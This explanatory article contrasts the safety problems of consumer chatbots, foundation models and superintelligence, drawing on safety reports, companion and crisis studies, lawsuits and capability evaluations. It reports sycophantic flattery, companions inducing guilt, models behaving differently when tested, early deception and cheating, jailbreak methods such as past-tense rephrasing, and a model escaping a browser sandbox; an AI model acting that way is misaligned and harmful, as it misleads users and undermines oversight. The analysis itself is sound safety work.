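# Consumer Chatbots, Foundation Models and Superintelligence as Separate Safety Problems

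## Models, systems and how their risks are assessed

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. It covers work on three different things, which are consumer chatbots, foundation models and superintelligence. A consumer chatbot is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that the public uses for open-ended conversation. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, which companies use to build chatbots and many other products. Superintelligence, which nobody has built, would be a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive domain.

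A parent who asks whether a chat app is safe wants to know what may happen to a fourteen-year-old who talks to it every evening. The answer depends on the app's current filters, instructions and handling of very long conversations. An official who asks whether the model behind the app is safe needs some idea of the worst that anyone could get out of the model, because other people can put it to other uses and some will deliberately avoid the app's filters.

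No system more able than any human exists to be tested, so the best available answer about its safety is an argument about whether people could still correct or stop it. A truthful "yes" to the parent is of little use to the official, and neither person's answer settles whether superintelligence would be safe.

### From training to product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. Governments started this series of reports after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which makes it about the closest thing the field has to a common reference.

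To build a chatbot, developers first collect an immense amount of text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. Choices at this stage affect safety. For example, researchers have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from learning about biological threats.

In the next step, pretraining, the developers set up a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. This process is repeated over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers.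 It can only continue text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

Post-training turns the base model into something closer to an assistant. Developers first train it on selected examples, such as good answers to typical requests. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more frequent. The reward can come from people's ratings of the answers or, in mathematics and computer code, from a program that checks whether the answer is right. Developers typically alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

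Much of the caution users see in a chatbot, such as refusing to help with a weapon, comes from post-training and is less reliable than it looks. Bengio and colleagues note that safety training does not always carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Putting a harmful request into the past tense, or into a language that is rare in the training data, has sometimes been enough to get around it. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had already noted that people cannot always spot mistakes in answers to difficult questions, and that training on their ratings may therefore reward answers whose mistakes are hard to see.

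To turn the model into a product, the company adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before every conversation. It adds filters that screen what users type and what the model produces. It may also add tools such as web search and a memory that stores details from earlier conversations and feeds them back in. The product also needs an interface, the window in which people type. None of these additions changes the model's weights, but they can greatly change what the user gets.

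Such additional software can also turn the same model into an agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. The same weights can run both a homework helper and a program that shops online. The weights alone do not determine how capable the resulting system is. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent improvement to post-training and to letting models use more computing power when they run, to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. A test score therefore holds for a given amount of computing power and a given set of tools, and someone with more of either may get better results from the same model.

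The company can deploy the system by offering it to the public as an app, letting other firms connect their own software to it, or giving it only to its own staff, which is called internal deployment. After deployment, the company collects feedback and changes the system, so a chatbot in October may differ from the chatbot of the same name in March.

### Model, system and general-purpose AI

An AI model is the trained network, the weights that turn inputs into outputs. An AI system is one or more models together with the other components that make them usable. In the 2025 edition, Bengio compared the model to an engine, with GPT-4 as an example of a model and the ChatGPT app as an example of a system. The 2026 edition keeps the distinction but updates the example. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes and capabilities with a chat interface, web access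 and other components. Someone who reports that "ChatGPT" gave a dangerous answer has therefore identified the system, but not which model produced the answer or whether a filter failed.

Official usage took a while to separate AI models from AI systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) lists several definitions from the European Commission. In 2018 the Commission described artificial intelligence as "systems that display intelligent behaviour". By 2025 it had a separate test for general-purpose models, based on the amount of computation used in training (more than 10^23 operations) and the kind of output.

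Both editions of the safety report use "general-purpose AI" as the umbrella term. A model qualifies if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, or if others can adapt it to do so, and a system qualifies if it runs on such a model. "Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model that developers design for adaptation, and a frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. The definition is broad enough to include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because scientists can use it for many different tasks within biology. By the 2025 definition, a tutoring program that only explains algebra is still a general-purpose system if it runs on a general-purpose model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) likewise keeps the general-purpose label for a model that someone has retrained for a single prediction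 task.

The term "general-purpose AI" is easily confused with artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Bengio warned readers against this in the 2025 edition. General-purpose AI exists, and hundreds of millions of people use it every week. The glossary of the 2026 edition describes AGI as "hypothetical", an AI that would do at least as well as people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, though other definitions exist. "General" means something different in each term. A model that writes passable poems, computer code and recipes is general-purpose even if any decent poet, programmer or cook would do better. To count as AGI, it would have to match people at all of these and at nearly everything else they do with their minds, and superintelligence would go well beyond that.

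### The parts of a risk assessment

Bengio and colleagues distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which are near synonyms in ordinary speech. A hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm, and a risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In their glossary, an AI system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malfunction or through misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm. This definition applies to systems, and whether a bare model can be safe or unsafe is disputed. Assessing a risk means estimating it and comparing the estimate with a standard of what is acceptable.

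To judge how serious a hazard such as a wrong drug dose is, an assessor must first specify the model and version, the filters around it and its users. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice and agreeing with false beliefs, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. An assessment of the original models would therefore not have held for the retrained ones, and repeating the standard tests would not have revealed the problem.

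A foundation model is designed to be adapted, so the object being assessed changes. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* notes that the model's builders need not know how others will retrain it or for what purpose. This makes it harder to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. A company can describe the context of its own chat app reasonably well, but when thousands of other firms may build on its model, it can describe only the contexts it has thought of.

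Exposure refers to who gets hurt. When someone asks a chatbot about a dose, that person is exposed, and perhaps a child in their care. A fault in a widely used model can affect more people, because it can appear in every product that runs on the model, in hospitals and banks at once. Misuse harms people other than the user, and the victim of an AI-written scam or a faked intimate image may never have used an AI system.

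Risk assessment combines the severity of a harm with its probability, and for AI the probability estimates are less reliable. Mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet numerical thresholds for reliability. Computer scientists cannot yet provide robust figures like these for AI, so most statements about likelihood are judgements, even when expressed as numbers. Assessors also have to choose a baseline. Some companies assess marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. This makes sense for a dose error that a web search would have produced anyway, but it can also make a dangerous model appear harmless because a competitor has already released one just as dangerous.

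Reversibility depends on whether people can undo the harm and whether they can withdraw whatever caused it. A company can change a chatbot's filter the same day, but that doesn't help a patient who has already taken the wrong dose. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the downloaded copies, and anyone who has one can remove the safeguards more easily than a user of the developer's own app could. Irreversibility is part of the definition of loss of control, the central fear about superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

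The risks differ most in the evidence available for assessing them. For the dose error, people can look at what has happened in real use. One study in a medical setting covered more than 300,000 real interactions and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses from models that had done well on standard tests. Records of this sort are the best evidence there is, but they become available only after people have been exposed to the risk, and companies keep much of the data to themselves.

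Tests before release avoid the first drawback but are less trustworthy. In 2025 Bengio described the existing evaluations as relying mainly on "spot checks", trials of a system in a set of specific situations. These often miss hazards because real use differs from the test. By the 2026 edition, it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, and they can behave differently in the two. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points, is more flexible than a fixed test because the attackers can adapt to what they find. But a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, since it may have had too little access or time.

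Evidence about harms that depend on future capabilities comes from laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theoretical analysis, and it is growing. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview in the online publication Transformer for the launch of the 2026 edition, Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The article mentions early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models. How much these signs in existing models reveal about a superintelligence is contested. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

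Policymakers therefore face what the same source calls an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave people unprotected. The dilemma seems much more severe for superintelligence than for chatbots. Waiting a year for better data on a chatbot exposes its users to harm in the meantime, but the data do arrive. Waiting for conclusive evidence of an irreversible loss of control could mean waiting until it has happened.

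Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For general-purpose AI this is often the developer, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating such decisions before release. The table roughly outlines what the decision covers in each case.

| | Consumer chatbot | Foundation model | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object assessed** | One product in its current version, with its filters, instructions and tools | The weights, in any system that someone may build on them | A system that does not exist yet |
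| **Typical hazard** | False or harmful answers, unhealthy reliance | Misuse, or one fault shared by many products | Loss of control |
| **Who is exposed** | Mainly the users | Users of every product built on it, and third parties | Potentially everyone |
| **Severity** | Mostly one person at a time, at worst a death | From minor errors to mass harm | Possibly catastrophic; experts disagree |
| **Reversibility** | The company can change or withdraw the product | The company can restrict its own service, but cannot recall published weights | No clear way back once control is lost |
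| **Main evidence** | Records of real use, incidents, user studies | Tests before release, red-teaming, incidents | Theory, forecasts, experiments on present models |

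## What a consumer chatbot is and how it can harm its users

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together reached billions of monthly users by late 2025. Someone can ask a consumer chatbot like these about a tax form, then about a rash, then about whether to leave a marriage. The company cannot list these conversations in advance, so the product is hard to test.

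An airline's customer-service bot may have the same kind of text box as a consumer chatbot, and may even run on the same model, but its job is to rebook flights. The airline can list most of what might go wrong. Ghosh and colleagues exclude such bots from their definition of a chatbot.

A chatbot mostly does harm through a person who reads an answer and then believes it, is emotionally affected by it or acts on it. An agent, which uses tools to pursue a goal, can do harm directly, such as by deleting a file or sending a payment before anyone has read anything. The two categories overlap, since a chatbot with web search already uses a tool.

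Companion chatbots are the hardest to separate from other chatbots. Some apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, are designed for a continuing relationship with a named character with a personality. But *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. By that definition, ChatGPT can be a companion to one user and only a reference tool to another, so counting only the users of companion apps underestimates how many people use chatbots for companionship. The distinction also matters legally, because several laws define companion chatbots separately and the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into them in 2025.

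### Which harms come from the chat window

In an appendix table, Ghosh and colleagues rate the association between each of nine types of harm and each of five classes of system as strong, partial or largely absent. The classes are AI in general, large language models (the text-producing models behind today's chatbots), chatbots of any kind including old rule-based ones, chatbots that run on large language models, and task-specific AI such as a program that predicts protein structures. Only chatbots that run on large language models get a strong rating for all nine harms.

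The authors assigned these marks by judgement. They give no incident counts and no procedure that another team could repeat, and the paper as a whole argues that the industry should move away from chatbots. The pattern of marks is still more informative than the total. In seven of the nine rows, at least one class besides the modern chatbot also gets a "strong". False information, for instance, is as much a problem of the language model alone as of the chatbot built on it. Two harms are strong only for the modern chatbot: loss of users' agency (roughly, their ability to direct the exchange and question what they are told) and harm to relationships. If the authors are about right, these two harms arise when a fluent model is combined with a conversational design, and an assessor who looked only at the model could miss them.

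The paper rates relational harm as only "partial" for chatbots in general, which may be too low for older ones. It opens with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist by matching patterns in what people typed. ELIZA's inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was disturbed by how readily people felt that it understood them, an effect that did not require a powerful model.

Some of the nine harms fall on people who have never used the chatbot. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, could reply to a stranger's social media post and have Grok make a fake picture of her undressed. The harms to users themselves are easier to trace to specific product choices.

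### Confident error

A search engine returns a page of links that the reader has to compare, while a chatbot usually returns one answer in well-formed paragraphs. Ghosh and colleagues see this design as a main source of overreliance, the habit of accepting output that one should have checked. The single answer leaves out other views without any sign of the omission. It rarely gives the reader a reason to doubt it, and it often ends with an offer of what to do next. References help less than one would hope, because an answer that includes them can look checked and still contain errors and misattributions.

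A tenant might ask a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit. The answer may be correct for a different country but wrong for hers, and she won't be able to tell from its tone.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct this. Ghosh and colleagues mention "Gell-Mann amnesia", in which people notice a source's errors on subjects they know but still trust it on other subjects. A lawyer who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case may still trust what it says about a mole on his back.

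Ghosh and colleagues offer limited evidence for these harms. They ran no experiment of their own, and some of the studies they cite are not about chatbots. Their evidence for the loss of professional skill includes a 2025 study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. Such software helps doctors spot growths in a video image, so it is task-specific AI by the paper's own classification. Ghosh and colleagues concede that the long-term effects of chatbots on how people think remain to be studied.

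Their remedies would be easier to study. They suggest that a chatbot offer several answers when a question has more than one, and show what each is based on. A company could give half its users that version, plant some mistakes in both versions, and count how many people in each half notice them.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy in a chatbot is the tendency to flatter users and agree with them rather than tell them the truth. It results from the design choice to train or tune a model on what people approve of. Such training can reward mistakes that raters cannot spot, and it can reward answers just because they are pleasant to read.

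The best-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days users were posting conversations in which the chatbot praised plainly bad ideas, including one in which it applauded a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. On 28 April OpenAI began replacing the update with an earlier version. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

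OpenAI released the update after the standard evaluations looked fine and the small group of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the live trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured users' approval, which flattery tends to increase.

This is fairly good evidence about causes, because the product stayed the same apart from one update, its behaviour changed within days, and the old behaviour returned with the old version. The experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which models retrained to sound warm agreed more often with false beliefs, supports the same conclusion. However, the evidence does not measure the harm. OpenAI's account explains how the flattery came about but does not estimate how many people acted on it. The rollback also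 removed only the extra flattery that the update had added. Some researchers regard the underlying tendency as a sign of a deeper problem with how developers train models.

### Emotional dependence

Many people use chatbots for company. Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by the American non-profit Common Sense Media that 52 per cent of US teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. They propose several ways in which a companion's features could make users dependent on it. Human relationships end or fade for ordinary reasons, such as a new job in another city, but a companion is available at any hour for as long as its developer runs the service. Replika users have reported guilt at the thought of deleting their companion, and some companions have reinforced this guilt with messages about being hurt or afraid. Knox and colleagues also list commercial incentives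 as a possible cause. The developers of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement, which favours whatever keeps people talking, whether or not it is good for them.

Knox and colleagues present these links as hypotheses and do not test them. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked at what users report. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, up to October 2025, and used a language model to pick out the passages in which someone describes an actual exchange with a companion. This left 8,207 exchanges. For each one, the model identified the companion's role and the benefits and harms that the user reported. It also checked for six signs of behavioural addiction, including using the chatbot to manage one's mood, anxiety after quitting and damage to other parts of one's life.

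Agarwal and colleagues sorted the companions into ten roles. Friends accounted for 36 per cent of the exchanges and romantic partners for 31 per cent. Of the exchanges with romantic partners, 38 per cent showed mood management and 15 per cent strong attachment. Disruption of daily life was more typical of less intimate roles, appearing in 25 per cent of exchanges with coaches, 19 per cent with guardians and 17 per cent with friends. The researchers recommend stricter requirements for high-risk roles, such as romantic companions. Judging by these figures, such a rule would miss much of the harm, because less intimate companions can also lead users to neglect a job or a marriage.

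These percentages describe exchanges that people chose to write about, so they can't be converted into rates among users. About 62 per cent of the posts came from the Replika community, and the researchers took only posts that other members had rated well from the Character.AI community. The threshold for a sign of addiction is also low. One user wrote about sending a companion a picture of a burrito and then sitting at work blushing and distracted. The model labelled this as two signs of addiction, though people in a new relationship behave much the same way. In a small sample, the model's labels for these signs matched those of human annotators 80 per cent of the time.

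Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the signs are inferences from text, not diagnoses, and they leave causal questions to studies that follow people over time. Benefits and harms were about equally common in the posts (11,245 benefits and 10,852 harms).

Studies of well-being have a similar problem. Ghosh and colleagues cite research finding that people with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and that more intensive use was associated with lower well-being. They conclude that relying on chatbots in place of human contact is dangerous. They may be right, but the same correlation would appear if chatbots had no effect and lonely people, whose well-being was already lower, used them more.

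### Failure in a crisis

A chatbot's response to a user who talks about suicide is easier to test directly, because a researcher can play the user. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test using six fictional people, from a teenager to an elderly widow. Most of the research team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. They wrote two versions of each person, one who thinks about suicide without a plan and one who has a plan with a means or a time. A language model played each version in ten conversations of twenty turns with each publicly available chatbot tested, for a total of 960 conversations.

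Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as agreeing with harmful beliefs, standing in for professional care or providing information about methods, and for seven protective ones. The table gives the share of conversations in which GPT-5.4 found at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

| Product tested | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
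|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (ChatGPT) | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even the two products with the lowest failure rates failed at least once in nearly half of their conversations. The companion apps listened without judgement, though less often than the general chatbots, but they seldom referred users to help. Liao and colleagues put their coverage of crisis referrals at 5.4 per cent, compared with 82.9 per cent for the general chatbots. Recognising the danger was not enough to do well either, since Grok recognised the risk in 85 per cent of its conversations and its results still placed it among the companion apps.

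The differences between the products also grew as the crisis deepened. When the simulated person had a plan, the share of bad conversations fell from 23.3 to 10 per cent for GPT-5.5 and rose from 65 to 100 per cent for Grok. The "Best Friend" character's average rose from 10.6 to 21.2 harmful instances per conversation. A test that covered only vague sadness would have missed most of this.

The design choice behind these failures is less clear than in the other cases. Liao and colleagues suspect that the cause is building products to maximise engagement, but they concede that their data cannot separate the effects of instructions, training and other controls. The three Character.AI characters use the same model in the same app, and their rates differ by less than eight percentage points, so what they share probably matters more than the personality written for each. Grok, which the team tested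 in its ordinary mode, did about as badly as the companion apps, so being a companion app can't be the whole explanation.

The exact numbers may be unreliable for several reasons. The simulated people live in Singapore and sometimes write in Singlish, the local variety of English, which a product trained mainly on American text may misread. The judge is an OpenAI model, and an OpenAI product has one of the two best results. The paper acknowledges that relying on a single judge may introduce bias. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours but did not mark the conversations. These problems seem unlikely to explain a gap between 10 and 90 per cent, though the order of adjacent products in the table may mean little. The companies also change these products without notice, so the figures describe them as they were in the middle of 2026.

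### Small rates among 800 million users

Simulations cannot show how many real people turn to a chatbot in a crisis. OpenAI published an estimate on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* quotes the company. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the calculation is short:

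800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

At that rate, a family doctor with 2,000 patients would see three of them in a week and might well call it rare. OpenAI also called such conversations extremely rare, but they involve 1.2 million people a week, more than the population of many cities. If ChatGPT responded well to, say, 99 per cent of these people, the remaining 1 per cent would still be 12,000 people every week.

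OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 per cent show signs of emotional dependence, but it warned that the numbers are rough and the categories overlap, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Adding these two figures to the one for suicidal users would count some people two or three times. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 to get a yearly total would overcount even more, since someone who is suicidal in March may well still be suicidal in April.

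OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million does not measure how many people ChatGPT made suicidal. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are thinking about suicide in a given week, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot. The figure could be the same whether the chatbot made people worse, had no effect or helped. Showing harm requires a comparison. Knox and colleagues define a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off overall than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. OpenAI's figure includes neither comparison, but it does show how many people a good or bad response could reach.

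### Causes in court and fixes in the product

A court may have to decide whether a chatbot caused one user's death. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged the suicidal thoughts of their sixteen-year-old son Adam, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. Adam died in April 2025, and his parents sued on 26 August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Part of their case concerns the product more than the model. They argue that OpenAI had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

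Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge joined the case with about a dozen similar suits and paused them all until a trial judge took over, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect fifty suits or more, and in August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the suits. By 1 December 2026 there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Apparently, no trial date has been set and no court has ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

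The chat logs in such suits can show in detail what a chatbot wrote to a real person over weeks or months, which a simulated conversation of twenty turns cannot. But they are a very selective record, because lawyers choose the passages, and because cases in which a chatbot talked someone out of suicide don't lead to lawsuits. A verdict for the Raines would be a finding about one death and would not show how common such deaths are.

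It is easier to determine whether a change to the product helps. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, and claimed in the October 2025 post that 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses fell short of its standards after the update. Its internal figure for conversations about self-harm and suicide was about 65 per cent. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* reports that independent clinicians who reviewed difficult test cases found 52 per cent fewer problematic answers than with GPT-4o.

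These are relative reductions, which mean little without the starting rate. A fall of 52 per cent from a failure rate of 40 per cent leaves about 19 per cent, while the same fall from 2 per cent leaves about 1. They also measure the answers, not what happened to the people who read them. Outsiders can check the answers without relying on the company. Liao and colleagues used only public interfaces and released their data and code, so another team could run the same simulated people before and after an update and see whether the failure rate changed.

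## What a foundation model is and which risks belong to it

In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that the model behind its new Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat app, and began work on correcting the training of later models. The new prompt helps people who use claude.ai, but a firm that builds a counselling app on the same model writes its own system prompt. Its app may therefore still have the weakness, and even a very thorough test of claude.ai would not reveal it.

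### The Stanford definition and its neighbours

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. In self-supervision, the training task comes from the data itself, as in next-word prediction, so nobody has to label the data by hand. People can adapt the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples or by describing the new task in a prompt.

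The group rejected "language model" as too narrow, because the same approach works for images and proteins. "General-purpose model" conveyed the many uses, but not that the model is unfinished and that other people will build on it. The group also chose "foundation" to suggest that a bad one endangers everything built on it, and admitted that it could not tell whether the existing foundations were sound.

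GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model since September 2026, is a foundation model, a large language model, a frontier model and a general-purpose AI model, but other models fit only some of these terms. CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text, is one of Stanford's original examples of a foundation model but is not a large language model. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, is a foundation model that nobody would now call a frontier model, since "frontier" depends on what else exists at the time. A program trained only on insurance letters to complete their sentences is a language model but not a foundation model. "General-purpose AI" can also refer to a whole system such as ChatGPT, whereas "foundation model" refers only to the model the system is built on.

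Foundation models are less unfinished than they were in 2021. Developers now often turn a model into a capable assistant themselves, and many of their customers adapt it with little more than a page of instructions. Such a model still meets the definition because customers can adapt it.

### Four tests of generality

The Stanford definition leaves open how wide a "wide range" of tasks must be. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, compare four tests for deciding this. They wrote while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and thought one draft definition was so broad that it might cover linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. In a survey they cite, 45 per cent of European start-ups believed their systems met the draft definition, and another 13 per cent weren't sure. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020,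 is a useful model to try the four tests on because it predates ChatGPT and looked much less like a finished product.

The simplest test is how many tasks a model can attempt. An authority lists distinct tasks and sets a minimum number, which one proposal put at ten. GPT-3 passes easily, since it can at least attempt most tasks that consist of reading and writing text. But the count depends on how the list divides tasks. The American occupational database O*NET has 19,500 task statements and lists recommending economic policies separately from advising on them. A crude autocomplete program could also attempt most writing tasks, though the results would be useless.

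A performance test counts only the tasks a model does well. Bommasani and colleagues call GPT-3's work "passable" on many tasks, so whether GPT-3 passes the test depends on the threshold the regulator sets. Developers who want to avoid regulation also have a reason to make their models look less capable than they are.

GPT-3's greatest strength is adaptability, the ease with which a model takes on new tasks. It can often pick up a task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. The video game AI Dungeon ran on a version of GPT-3 customised for fantasy role-playing, and players found prompts that gave them access to the model's other abilities, which nobody could do with a face-recognition program. This matters for safety because a harmless-looking product can give users access to everything the underlying model can do.

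The test of emergence is whether abilities appear as models grow, without anyone having trained for them. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly its weights), compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2. According to Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had trained for or anticipated GPT-3's ability to learn a task from the prompt. GPT-3 passes this test too, but only in hindsight. Testers who see no emergent abilities in a model may not have tried the right input.

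Uuk and colleagues suggest that passing any one of the four tests should be enough, although they would prefer to consider all four together. A weakness of the any-one rule is that the crude autocomplete program would qualify on quantity alone unless the authority also checked its performance. Adaptability seems closest to the Stanford definition, and it is also why one model ends up in so many products.

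### What goes wrong when many products share a model

Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford use the word "homogenization" for the growing reliance on a few shared models. Google Search, with about 4 billion users, already relied partly on the language model BERT in 2021. Both improvements and flaws in a shared model can spread to every product that runs on it. The Stanford group wrote that adapted models "blindly" inherit such flaws, which is a little too strong, because a product's builder who knows about a flaw can filter the outputs or retrain the model.

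Sharing a model also weakens second opinions. Suppose each of two medical apps misses a certain drug interaction 2 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss it in 0.04 per cent of cases (0.02 × 0.02). If both run on the same model, they may tend to fail on the same questions, and the figure could be close to 2 per cent. A doctor who compared the two apps would then gain almost nothing, and testing each app separately would not reveal the problem.

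Another risk at this level is that anyone who can get past the safeguards can use whatever the model has learned. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, in this case for help with cyberattacks. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

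1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent. OpenAI also uses classifiers, separate programs that detect dangerous requests, and watches risky accounts more closely. The calculation only shows why the company doesn't rely on refusals alone.

Classifiers protect only the conversations in which they are switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over about eleven months. The figure counts exchanges without that protection, not dangerous answers, and most contractors presumably had no interest in weapons. Still, they had access to any information about biology the model could provide, with one fewer safeguard.

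Someone who steals a model's weights and has enough computing power can run the model without any of its outer safeguards, such as classifiers and monitoring by the company. OpenAI's protections for Astra include stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Encryption doesn't prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first one's answers without needing its weights. Anthropic describes illicit distillation as a threat in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The new model may have only part of the original's ability, but it need not have the original's safeguards.

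When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without stealing them. Outside researchers can then study the model, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to anyone. But the developer cannot recall the copies. A company that hosts its model can keep adjusting the safeguards. Anthropic tuned the classifiers of Claude Fable 5.2 so that they blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than those of version 5.1, and it could tighten them again. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in a published model a year after its release, the developer can only warn people and publish a safer version. An assessment before open release therefore has to cover what people may learn to do with the model later, which is much harder than testing what they can do with it now.

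### Capability evaluations and thresholds

The risks of theft and open release depend on what the model can do without its safeguards. Developers try to measure this with capability evaluations. They give the model tasks related to a particular harm, such as finding security holes or troubleshooting a biology experiment, and try to get its best performance. This is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, tools, more computing time and versions of the model that refuse less. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer requires stronger safeguards.

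OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things: find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, at all levels of severity and without human help; or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had such abilities. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received.

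*Path to Astra* reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, Astra started from a web page and managed to run commands on the computer outside the browser's protective sandbox. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

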